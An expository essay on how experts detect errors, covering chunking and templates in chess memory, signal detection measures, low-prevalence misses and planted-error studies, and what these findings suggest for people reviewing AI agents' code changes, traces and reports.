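# How experts detect errors: chunking, schemas and pattern recognition, and what carries over to reviewing AI agents' work

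## What it means to detect an error, and why experts were studied

Error detection means noticing that something is wrong, whether in a chess position, an X-ray, a computer program or a paragraph of text. People with long practice in a field often do it sooner and more reliably than beginners, and psychologists have spent decades trying to work out why. Most of their explanations concern what the expert has stored in memory and how quickly the material in front of her brings it to mind. The subject now has a practical side as well, because somebody has to check the work of AI agents. These systems carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code runner, and they produce reports and program changes.

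Suppose that an agent has changed the login code of a website, and that two programmers review the change, one with years of experience on web servers and one who started a few months ago. To keep a visitor logged in, the server sends cookies to the browser. These are short pieces of text, each on its own line at the head of the reply. The agent's new code joins the cookies with commas into a single line. The beginner understands the code, finds it tidy and reads on, but the experienced programmer stops. *CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of coding agents on tasks that span several software projects, describes a real case of this bug, in which a program merged several cookies into one header line and logins failed.

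### Detection, diagnosis and correction

To detect an error, a programmer only has to stop at it. The experienced programmer may stop with nothing more than a feeling that cookies don't usually look like this. She diagnoses the error when she can say what kind it is and why it is an error: cookies can contain dates, and the dates contain commas, so a browser cannot tell where one cookie ends and the next begins. The beginner might have managed the diagnosis. If she knows the rule about commas from a course, she will be able to explain the fault once a colleague points at the line, but she had no reason to stop there on her own.

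Correction is a further step, and a person can fail at it after getting everything else right. In the real case, the fix required changes to two projects, with oauth2-proxy keeping the cookies as a list and Higress sending each one separately. A programmer who changed only one project could explain the bug correctly and still leave the website mishandling its cookies.

Research on human error makes similar distinctions. Zapf and Reason defined detection as becoming aware of an error, whether or not one knows its type or cause. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005), a review of the field, adopts this definition. Sellen and Norman placed a stage of identification between detection and recovery, and held that people can detect an error without identifying it, or identify it without recovering from it. Identification and recovery are other names for diagnosis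 and correction, though usage varies: Zapf and Reason used "diagnosis" for detection and explanation together. Some observations also support the scheme. Allwood and Montgomery studied people solving statistics problems and recorded episodes in which the solver was puzzled by a result but could offer no hypothesis about it, which is detection on its own. In other episodes, a strange result immediately led the solver to a guess about the mistake.

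Most of this research is about how people detect their own errors, which limits how far it applies to reviewing an agent's work. Someone who pours milk into the coffee machine instead of water can compare the act with what she meant to do. A reviewer has no memory of the agent's intention, so she has to compare its work with the original request or with her own knowledge of how such tasks normally go. But outsiders have an advantage in detecting one kind of error, a faulty plan carried out correctly, because the person following the plan sees no mismatch between intention and action. Blavier and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Woods in which operators easily caught their own slips of execution but needed a newcomer to notice that they had misread the situation.

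*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a small study, shows that people can notice an agent's error and still fail to correct it. Twelve employees of a technology company used an agent that browses the web. One task was to find out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three arrived at the right answer. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days, and the participants who noticed this disagreed about whether a correct answer should use the average price, the maximum or only weekend prices.

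### What an agent hands over

A reviewer of an agent's work can check more than the final answer. If the agent worked on a program or a document, the reviewer can look at the files it changed, which programmers usually read as a list of lines added and removed. There may also be a trace, which records the agent's steps, tool results and stated reasons. In the aquarium study, the trace held the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots of the browser. For coding agents, *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) divides the trace into iterations. An iteration usually starts with a thought in plain language, followed by actions such as opening a file or running a test, each with its result.

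These traces get long. Sohail and colleagues collected 7,581 pull requests (proposed changes that wait for a project's developers to accept them) from GitHub's Copilot agent. The median first run took 35 iterations and about 15 minutes. With later runs included, in which the agent responded to developers' comments, the median was 44 iterations and 19 minutes. When the researchers converted such records into a structured form by hand to check their software, each one took about two hours. That is slower than reading, but it gives some idea of how long a full inspection would take. On the harder tasks of *CrossSWE*, the length depended heavily on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 33 and 29 steps, while three open-source models averaged between 142 and 182.

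The changes themselves are often short. In a random sample of 790 commits (saved changes) by the coding agent Claude Code, *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports a median of 70 added lines, a mean of 3,743 and a maximum of 1.6 million. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests also tend to be smaller and more localised than people's, and that they change fewer files. Some tasks require more code. In two thirds of the *CrossSWE* tasks, the human developers' own solution altered more than 200 lines. But a typical code change fits on a screen or two, and the trace or an occasional enormous change is more likely to be too long for a reviewer to manage.

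### A small store and a large one

Even seventy lines are far more than anyone can keep in mind at once. Short-term memory, which holds what a person is attending to at the moment, has room for about seven unrelated symbols on the standard measure, as Chase and Ericsson (1982) recount in *Skill and Working Memory*. Long-term memory holds vastly more, since it stores what a person has learned over a lifetime, but they can't use that knowledge until something brings it to mind.

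Short-term and long-term memory can work together through labels. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) proposed that when a player recognises a familiar group of pieces, short-term memory holds only a label for the group, while the group itself stays in long-term memory. They estimated that recognising a group and storing its label takes about two seconds, after which the player can retrieve each element in some hundreds of milliseconds. They assumed that short-term memory has room for only about five labels, but each label can stand for several pieces. The same would apply to code. An experienced programmer may store a dozen lines under one label, "refresh the session", which leaves most of her short-term memory free for whatever is unusual about them. A beginner has to hold the lines more or less one at a time.

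A chunk is a familiar group of items that a person stores in long-term memory and recognises as one unit. A schema is broader. It is organised knowledge of how a type of situation normally looks or unfolds, such as the knowledge that a server sends each cookie on its own line.

Chase and Ericsson trained a man to repeat strings of digits read to him at one per second. On the first day he managed seven, like most people. Over two years and 264 sessions, his best rose to 82. They credited associations with things he already knew, a stored structure that kept the digits in order, and practice that made both faster to use. Most explanations of expert error detection are similar, in that experts use long-term memory to get around the small capacity of short-term memory. In all of them, long-term memory helps only when the new material resembles something the person has already learned.

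### Who counts as an expert

To test such explanations, psychologists give the same material to people who have the stored knowledge and people who don't. Chess is the most convenient field for telling the two groups apart, because players have ratings computed from their results against other rated players. These ratings measure performance rather than years of experience.

Medical studies often define expertise by job grade. In *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice*, the novices were seven medical students, and the experts were three senior residents and one fully qualified radiologist. The experts had harder cases overall, but they got 73% right and took 93 seconds a case, while the students got 36% right and took 126 seconds. Higher grade went with better performance in this study, but four people is a very small sample of experts.

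Programming research has relied on hours and years of experience to identify experts. In a 1985 experiment by Wiedenbeck, described in *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020), ten programmers with an average of 20,000 hours in their languages did significantly better at identification tasks than ten with about 500. A gap in experience that wide would probably separate people on almost any measure. Years of experience are a much weaker guide to performance among working professionals. *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research* (2015) reports that Sonnentag found no correlation between years of experience and differences in professionals' performance, though she cited results that experience does matter for students. A 2014 article by Bergersen and colleagues, however, linked the first few years of experience to performance. These findings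 are compatible if practice matters a lot early on and individual differences matter more later, which is roughly what the 2015 review suggests.

A more direct test comes from Peitek, Mucke and colleagues (2023), in *Correlates of Programmer Efficacy and Their Link to Experience*. They showed 37 programmers up to 32 short Java programs and scored each person by correct answers per minute. The usual measures of experience predicted the score poorly, while people's own estimates of their skill and signs of eagerness to learn predicted it better. Most of the participants were students, and the task was to understand code, not to find faults in it, so the result may not hold for veteran reviewers. It still casts doubt on the many studies that sort participants by years alone. *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (2018) notes that researchers tend to agree that expertise means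 outstanding performance, but then measure it in years or months.

One likely reason for the weakness is that years of experience measure only how long someone has done the work. A programmer can approve changes for a decade without learning which of her approvals let a bug through. When an experiment finds that "experts" did no better than novices, the first question is how the researchers chose the experts.

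Measured performance on the task is the better test of expertise, provided that the measure separates the ability to tell errors from correct work (the statistic d′) from a tendency to report errors (the statistic called criterion). Speed is a poor substitute. *Don't overthink it*, a study of people looking for errors in business process diagrams, found no significant link between expertise and total viewing time. Experts diagnosed syntax errors quickly but took longer on diagrams that had no errors. This makes some sense, because a reader can stop after finding an error but has no similar signal that a diagram is correct.

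### De Groot's question

Chess, where differences in strength are clear, was also where the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot began in the 1940s. He wanted to know what strong players do differently when they choose a move. He had players of very different strength, some of them grandmasters, think aloud over a position, and he compared how many moves they considered and how deeply they searched. According to Chase and Simon's summary, he found no gross differences. Masters examined about as many possibilities as weaker players, perhaps fewer, but they examined good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones. Masters could also reconstruct a position almost perfectly after seeing it for a few seconds. The difference seemed to lie mainly in what they saw on the board before much deliberate analysis.

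If error detection works in a similar way, the experienced programmer stopped at the cookie line because of what she saw there, and the reasoning came afterwards. Detection would then depend heavily on what is visible. A chess position fits in one view and comes from a game whose patterns a strong player has met thousands of times. An agent's trace may run to dozens of steps, too many for a reader to take in together. The agent's code may look familiar and still do the wrong thing, or the fault may be something missing. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 333 bugs in Python code from systems such as Codex and CodeGen, both now old. The bugs that people considered hardest to find and fix came from misreading the task and from missing corner cases, the unusual inputs that a program ought to handle. Neither mistake necessarily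 produces an odd-looking line, just as the estimated youth price at the aquarium could pass for a real one. So for each mechanism identified in research on experts, the question is which features of the material it depends on, and whether an agent's report, code change or trace has them.

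## How a reviewer's ability to detect errors is measured

A reviewer's catch rate means little without the rate at which she objects to sound work, since she could catch every error in a report by objecting to every line. Signal detection theory therefore uses separate statistics for her skill at telling errors from sound work (d′) and her readiness to object (the criterion).

### Evidence and a threshold

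Suppose a reviewer reads a list of claims and flags each one or lets it pass. The theory assumes that each claim gives her some amount of evidence that something is wrong, which one can picture as a position on a line. Faulty claims usually produce more of this evidence than sound ones, but a sound claim may be oddly worded, and a wrong number may look ordinary. Over many claims, the evidence forms two overlapping bell curves, with the curve for faulty claims further to the right.

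The reviewer flags a claim when the evidence against it passes a threshold. Flagging a faulty claim is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging a sound claim is a false alarm, and letting it pass is a correct rejection. Her hit rate H is the share of faulty claims she flags, and her false-alarm rate F is the share of sound claims she flags. Together, these two rates describe her performance completely.

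If she lowers her threshold, both rates rise. To get more hits without more false alarms, she needs the curves to overlap less, which means that faulty claims have to look more different to her from sound ones. The statistic d′ ("d prime"), or sensitivity, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of her threshold from the point midway between the peaks. If both curves have the same width, one can calculate both from the two rates:

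d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A reviewer who flags 84% of faulty claims and 16% of sound ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. If her d′ is 0, she flags faulty and sound claims equally often. Her c is positive if she is reluctant to flag claims and negative if she flags them easily.

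A single pair of rates describes the reviewer's performance at only one threshold. If the reviewer instead rates how suspicious each claim is, researchers can calculate the rates at several thresholds. They first count only the most suspicious ratings as flags and compute H and F, then include the next level of suspicion and recompute them, and so on. Plotting H against F gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty claim gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

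### Experts checking an AI's ratings

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured this kind of detection on the output of *EduPanel*, a set of three AI agents that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy, use of examples and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience, recruited from universities in Taiwan, first watched twelve videos and scored each on ten qualities without seeing the AI's scores. In a second round, they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and could revise their own scores.

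The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points from the original. The experts knew that "the assistant can be wrong", but not that anyone had changed any of its scores. The researchers discarded eight doubtful replacements, which left 26 planted errors to compare with 80 scores they considered correct. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

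Putting 0.44 and 0.10 into the formulas gives a d′ of about 1.13 and a c of about 0.72. The experts could tell wrong scores from right ones moderately well and were fairly reluctant to object. The area under the ROC curve was 0.77, close to the 0.79 expected from a d′ of 1.13.

These values of d′ and c come from rates pooled over all twelve experts, and pooling distorts both. Suppose two reviewers each have a d′ of 2, but one has a c of −1 and the other a c of 1. The first flags 98% of faulty items and 50% of sound ones, while the second flags 50% of faulty items and 2% of sound ones. Averaging their rates gives 74% and 26%, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.28 rather than 2. Differences between reviewers' thresholds usually pull the pooled c towards zero as well. The typical expert in the study was probably somewhat better at telling the scores apart, and somewhat more reluctant, than the pooled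 figures suggest.

The 44% is hard to generalize to other kinds of review. Each expert had already scored the same quality of the same video, so she could compare the AI's score with her own. Someone reviewing an agent's report has seldom done the work first, which probably makes errors harder to notice. But scores for teaching quality are partly subjective, and the experts' own blind scores agreed only moderately, so a plainly false statement might be easier to catch than a score that is two points too high. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because some of the experts' objections to "correct" scores may have been reasonable. A score counted as correct if it was within one point of the reference, which a single researcher had set after reading the AI's comments. However, the ROC area hardly changed when Dong and colleagues used references based only on the experts' blind scores.

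### What the rates mean for a report

Now suppose that an agent writes a report with 200 claims, 10 of them wrong, and that a reviewer checks it with the same hit and false-alarm rates. She catches about 4 of the 10 errors and also flags 19 of the 190 sound claims. Her false-alarm rate of 10% sounds low, but under a fifth of her flags are correct because the report has far more sound claims than wrong ones. If she takes five minutes to look into each flag, she works for nearly two hours, mostly on sound claims. The claims she lets pass still contain about six errors, which is a little over 3% of them, compared with 5% in the whole report.

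She could do better by moving her threshold, but the best position depends on how common errors are and how much each kind of mistake costs. A claim is worth flagging when the expected cost of letting it pass is higher than the expected cost of flagging it. Let p be the prevalence, the share of claims that are wrong, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. With bell curves of equal width, the best criterion is:

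c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]

When half of all claims are wrong and the two mistakes cost the same, the fraction inside the brackets is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best threshold lies midway between the peaks. Rarer errors push the threshold up, and costlier misses push it down. For the report with 10 wrong claims in 200 and a reviewer whose d′ is 1.13, the formula gives these results:

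| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best c | Errors caught, of 10 | Sound claims flagged, of 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.61 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 4 | 17 |
| 19 | 0 | 7 | 54 |
| 100 | −1.47 | 10 | 155 |

If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the reviewer should approve practically everything, because she would be wrong more often by flagging claims than by approving them. If a miss is a hundred times as bad, she should flag about four fifths of the sound claims, so she might as well check the whole report. The EduPanel experts' threshold would be right if a miss were between eight and nine times as bad as a false alarm. She can't catch many errors while raising few false alarms just by moving her threshold. She also needs a higher d′, which experts are supposed to have.

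### When errors are rare

People tend to raise their thresholds when the thing they are looking for is rare, even if missing it would be serious. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants searched for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of trials. They missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively, according to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

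Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that people made many of these misses by pressing the wrong key. Their twenty participants looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food, and answered in under three seconds on average. People who could not change an answer missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 31% when only 2% did. Another group, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed 27% of the rare tools before corrections and 10% after. They had noticed many of the tools just after pressing "absent" out of habit.

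This explanation fits fast, repetitive tasks better than slow ones. Fleck and Mitroff pointed out that radiologists take 30 to 90 seconds over an X-ray, so answering too quickly is unlikely to explain their misses. They also cited a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not significantly affect how accurately people read medical images. So it was unclear whether experts doing their normal work would show the effect.

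Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones into the routine hospital work of 14 breast radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience. They added these slowly enough that cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases instead of the usual 0.3%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. In the laboratory, all six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but the difference was not statistically significant.

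The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues doubted that motivation explained the result, since people would be expected to try harder with apparently real patients. By the formulas above, the threshold moved as expected, with a c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory. But d′ was also lower in the clinic, at 1.37 against 1.79, which a change of threshold alone would not cause. With so few cases and rates pooled over different readers, the gap in d′ may be noise, or something about clinical work other than prevalence may have made the cancers harder to see.

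A larger body of evidence supports a shift in threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average. The average difference in sensitivity was 0.13, which was not distinguishable from zero. The size of the threshold shift did not differ reliably between novices and professionals. The 1.8 estimate may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data. But the direction of the shift was consistent enough that the researchers expect future studies to find it too.

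Caruso and colleagues also found that the criterion shifted more when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Some experiments without feedback showed no shift. A programmer who approves an agent's code change rarely learns immediately whether she was right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how much her criterion rises.

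Some of the misses may also come from inattention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of the displays. They followed a quarter of the searches with a question about whether the person had been thinking about something else. People whose minds had wandered were less accurate, and once the analysis accounted for this, prevalence often explained little more. The researchers still concluded that prevalence probably has some direct effect. Telling a reviewer to flag more readily does not help with a page she read without thinking about it.

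Overall prevalence can also hide large differences between kinds of error. In a game, players who searched luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the same holds for agents' reports, a reviewer who often finds wrong dates could get better at noticing them and still overlook an invented source because she has rarely seen one.

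One remedy for the low-prevalence effect is to have people point out the item most similar to a target in every display, whether or not a target is present. This greatly reduced the effect in three experiments reported in *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*. A reviewer could similarly look for the claim most likely to be wrong instead of asking whether the report contains an error, but the experiments don't show that this works for text.

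### Planting errors

Researchers plant errors mainly because they can't compute a hit rate without knowing how many errors there were, including those nobody noticed. In ordinary work, a missed error may be discovered months later or never, so a record of the errors reviewers found reveals little about what they missed. Evans and colleagues suggested that hospitals could regularly insert known cases into screening to check quality. Those cases would have to stay separate from real decisions, as the researchers ensured by blocking any official report on the invented patients. A company that planted bugs to test its code reviewers would likewise have to make sure the bugs never reached its customers.

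Planted errors only measure how well reviewers catch similar errors. Dong and colleagues kept only those that a person could check from the video itself, without outside knowledge. That makes the scoring fairer, but it excludes a kind of error that matters in practice. One of their biology videos placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division, a mistake nobody had planted. The AI judge caught it, but all twelve experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the blind round.

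Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure, because it makes errors more common. In EduPanel, the researchers altered 34 of the 120 scores, far more than a good report should get wrong. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes experiments in which researchers added fake targets to a simulated screening task to make people flag more. In one, participants found more of the targets, but their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and their sensitivity did not improve. A high catch rate on densely planted errors may therefore overestimate what the same reviewer would catch when errors are rare.

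### Several errors in one document

The calculations so far assume a list of separate claims, each right or wrong. A long report isn't divided up like that, and the false-alarm rate depends on how one divides it. In the example, 19 false alarms among 190 sound claims gave a rate of 10%. If someone counted every name, number and inference separately and found 950 sound items, the same 19 false alarms would give a rate of 2%. With the hit rate unchanged, d′ would rise from 1.13 to 1.90 without any change in the reviewer's work.

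Scoring the whole report as one item avoids the counting, but a reviewer who objects to a sound paragraph gets credit for a hit if there is an error ten pages later. This scoring also hides how many errors she found. Finding one error can make her less likely to find the next, which radiologists call satisfaction of search. Scientific American's *Tumors and concealed weapons beware* quotes researchers who describe it as a known difficulty whenever the number of targets is unknown.

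Radiologists face the same measurement problem, since a scan may contain several lesions and a reader may mark any spot on it. Free-response ROC methods let the reader make any number of marks and rate her confidence in each. A mark close enough to a real lesion counts as a hit, and any other mark is false. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* plots the share of all lesions found against the average number of false marks per case, neither of which requires counting correct rejections.

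The method carries over to documents fairly directly. Suppose a reviewer reads five reports containing 20 errors in total and marks 14 passages, 8 with an error and 6 without. She has found 40% of the errors, with 1.2 false marks per report. If only the marks she was confident about are counted, she might have found 25%, with 0.2 false marks per report. Each confidence level gives a point on the curve. But the number of false marks has no upper limit, so the area under the curve has none either, which makes it awkward as a score.

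An alternative version replaces false marks per case with the share of error-free cases that received any false mark. *MP2RAGE vs. MPRAGE surface-based morphometry in focal epilepsy*, a study of brain scans, explains that both axes then end at 1, so the area under the curve can serve as a summary. *Computer-aided detection of brain metastasis on 3D MR imaging* uses a related score, the probability that a real lesion gets a higher rating than a false mark, with unmarked lesions included in the calculation. The difficulty with long reports is that few of them may be entirely free of errors. *EXTRACOLONIC FINDINGS*, a study of CT scans, had very few normal cases in one of its analyses, so it used false marks from all cases instead.

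Errors that depend on each other are still a problem with free-response methods. Suppose an agent misreads one price and uses it in six later calculations. A reviewer may find all seven mistakes by noticing the price, or miss them all by overlooking it. Counting seven independent hits or misses would make the result look more certain than it is and give that report too much influence on the score. The lung study limits this influence by giving the lesions in each case weights that add up to one, so that a patient with many nodules counts no more than a patient with one. One can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole documents, as Dong and colleagues did with videos. They repeatedly drew random sets of videos and recalculated the results, although they acknowledged that twelve videos are too few for this to be fully reliable.

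Omissions are harder to score than errors in the text because the reviewer has no sentence to mark. If an agent's report leaves out a cost it should have included, researchers have to decide in advance where a comment about it would count as a hit.

### Comparing experts with novices

If experts catch 70% of the errors in a test and flag 30% of the sound items, while novices catch 50% and flag 15%, both groups have a d′ of about 1.05. The experts catch more errors only because they are readier to object. A fair comparison therefore has to report false alarms as well as catches, and preferably d′ and c for each person, since pooling the data can hide differences or create them. Someone who catches every error has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite, so researchers should also state how they adjusted it. Caruso and colleagues used a common rule that replaces a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N),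 where N is the number of faulty items. With only five faulty items, a rate of 1 becomes 0.9.

Both groups also need the same material, the same share of faulty items and the same instructions about which mistakes are worse, because each can move the threshold. Radiology studies typically measure accuracy with signal detection statistics, as Sheridan and Reingold (2017) note in *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*. Where an item can contain several errors, researchers should report whether people marked the right place as well as whether they rejected the item. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* reports the two separately.

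Researchers comparing reviewers should also explain how they decided what counted as an error, and report the share caught for each type and size of error. In EduPanel, the same twelve experts caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest, a bigger gap than the one between the hypothetical experts and novices.

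## How chess players recognise familiar patterns

The masters De Groot studied could rebuild a chess position after a brief look. Chase and Simon wanted to identify the units in which players remember a position, so they gave two tasks to a master, a good amateur (rated "Class A") and a beginner.

### Copying a position and rebuilding it from memory

In the copying task, the player reproduced a position from one board on an empty board next to it, looking back as often as he liked. Chase and Simon filmed him and assumed that he took in one chunk per glance. In the memory task, he saw the position for five seconds and then rebuilt it without looking again, so they identified chunks from the pauses between pieces. Because players in the copying task had seldom taken more than two seconds between pieces from the same glance, Chase and Simon treated a longer gap in the memory task as the start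 of a new chunk.

To test whether these boundaries were meaningful, they examined how each piece related to the next one placed. Two pieces can attack or defend each other, stand on adjacent squares, have the same colour or be of the same type. About a third of all possible pairs in the game positions had none of these relations. Among successive pairs that players copied from a single glance, 3% had none, compared with 20% when the player looked back in between. Pairs in which a pawn defends an adjacent pawn made up 23% of those copied within a glance, but about 1% of those separated by a new glance and under 2% of all possible pairs. The two-second pauses in the memory task separated related from unrelated pieces in much the same way.

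Recall rose with skill. About twenty moves into a game, with 24 to 26 pieces left on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly on his first attempt, the amateur 8 and the beginner 4. Late in a game, with 12 to 15 pieces left, the master's lead over the amateur shrank to 8 against 7. De Groot's masters had done better, placing 23 or 24 pieces out of 25. Chase and Simon suspected that their own choice of positions explained the difference, since some came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained that he couldn't get the "sense" of those. On nine calmer positions from a puzzle book, the master got 81% right, the amateur 49% and the beginner 33%. The master recognised the games that four of the nine came from, always within a second, but he remembered those positions hardly better than the others (83% against 79%), so knowing the game did not explain his advantage.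 The advantage disappeared when Chase and Simon scrambled the pieces, which shows that it depended on their arrangement.

Most of the master's chunks were ordinary. Of the 77 he produced in 14 positions, 60 were chains of pawns, clusters of pieces of one colour, or the formation around a castled king, which shelters near the corner behind a row of pawns. His first chunk in a position averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.6 for the amateur and 2.4 for the beginner, as Chase and Simon expected. But he also recalled more chunks per position, 7.7 against 5.7 and 5.3. This conflicted with their view that masters have bigger chunks but can hold only as many at once as weaker players. They suggested that he might have organised chunks into larger groups, or might have guessed some pieces correctly instead of remembering them.

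### From a glance to a stored chunk

The explanation relied on EPAM, a computer model of perception and memory by Feigenbaum and Simon. Its main part is a discrimination net, a branching series of tests like the identification key in a wildflower guide. In 1973, Simon and Gilmartin built a chess version called MAPP. It starts from a conspicuous piece, such as a white king one square from the corner, and tests what stands around it. If a rook is beside the king, the program follows one branch, and if a pawn is in front, it follows a further branch from there. Eventually it reaches a stored chunk, in this case a castled king with its rook and pawns.

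The program then places a pointer to the chunk in short-term memory and moves to another conspicuous piece. It repeats this until short-term memory is full, at about seven pointers, or no conspicuous pieces remain. To rebuild the position, it follows each pointer to its chunk and retrieves the pieces and their squares. A program with more chunks, or larger ones, can recall more of the board with the same number of pointers.

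EPAM also learns. When the net sorts an object to a chunk that does not match it, the model adds a new test and branch to separate the two from then on. If the chunk matches but is incomplete, the model adds detail to it. A net that begins with a few crude distinctions can eventually distinguish dozens of pawn formations. Gobet's *A computer model of chess memory* describes a successor to MAPP in which chunks can contain other chunks and short-term memory changes as the program looks around the board. His later program, CHREST, continues this line.

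Chase and Simon proposed that recognising a chunk during play brings to mind moves that the player has learned to associate with it. For example, a strong player who sees an isolated pawn, which has no pawn of its own colour on the neighbouring columns, will probably think of putting a knight on the square in front of it. This would explain how masters come up with good moves before they have calculated much. It also means that the chunk's label in short-term memory gives access to knowledge of what usually goes with the pattern, which a beginner looking at the same pieces doesn't have.

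### Where the figure of 50,000 chunks comes from

Books and articles on expertise often state that a chess master knows about 50,000 chunks, an estimate that, according to Gobet in *Chunks*, came from computer simulations and mathematical extrapolation. A program called MAPP recalled about as many pieces as a Class A player, and Simon and Gilmartin calculated how many more chunks a program would need to reach a master's level. The result was a range from 10,000 to 100,000, which later writers usually shortened to 50,000, as Gobet and Simon (1998) note in *Expert Chess Memory*.

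The estimate depends on what counts as a separate chunk. Holding, a psychologist who criticised the theory, argued that about 2,500 would be enough if a chunk records only how pieces stand relative to each other. A player could then use the same chunk for a formation on either side of the board, or for one shifted by a few squares. But players remember positions less well when an experimenter mirrors or shifts them, so chunks seem to record which squares the pieces occupy. Gobet and Simon (1996) drew this conclusion in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, and their comparison of a simulation with human players also supported the usual figure.

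Gobet and Simon estimate that learning a chunk takes 5 to 10 seconds. At that rate, a player could learn 50,000 chunks in about 70 to 140 hours, if they never forgot or repeated any. Masters practise for many times as long, so the number is feasible. But it comes from a model fitted to recall, and a different model could produce the same scores with a very different number of chunks. For error detection, the order of magnitude matters more than the exact figure. If masters need tens of thousands of patterns for one board with 32 pieces, a short training course is unlikely to give a reviewer the equivalent for computer code.

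### Why chunks became templates

When experimenters made players do another task before rebuilding a position, recall hardly suffered. If the players had held the position only as labels in short-term memory, any other task that used short-term memory should have wiped it out. *Five Seconds or Sixty?* cites these results and also points out that masters can recall several boards shown one after the other, which should take more labels than short-term memory can hold. Masters also described positions in terms of openings and plans, which chunks of four or five pieces are too small to capture.

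In response, Gobet and Simon (1996) revised the theory in *Templates in chess memory*. They proposed that a chunk a master meets often enough grows into a template, with a fixed core and open slots. The core might hold the pawns and pieces that almost always occur in one type of position, and a slot might hold the current piece on a square whose occupant varies. A template takes a long time to learn, but the player can then fill its slots within seconds, and the new information survives an interruption because the template is in long-term memory. Templates also contain pointers to plans, typical moves and other templates. Ericsson and Kintsch's theory of long-term working memory is a rival explanation of this rapid storage.

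If masters use templates, they should put pieces back on the board in much larger groups than the master in Chase and Simon's 1973 study did. In *Expert Chess Memory*, Gobet and Simon repeated both tasks with 26 players recruited in Switzerland: 5 masters, 9 players in the next class down ("experts") and 12 in Class A. The players used a computer and placed each piece separately with a mouse. Chase and Simon's players had picked up real pieces, sometimes several at once, so the number of pieces a hand can hold could have limited the size of a chunk.

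The two-second boundary held up well. After the researchers subtracted the time needed to move the mouse, about 80% of the gaps within a glance were shorter than two seconds, compared with only about 1% of the gaps between glances. Masters recalled 92% of the pieces in game positions, experts 57% and Class A players 32%. The masters' largest chunk in a position typically contained about 17 pieces in the memory task and 14 when copying, compared with 5 for the earlier master in the memory task. In the memory task, the masters produced less than one chunk more than the Class A players. Their advantage therefore came almost entirely from the size of their chunks, which removed the awkward result from 1973.

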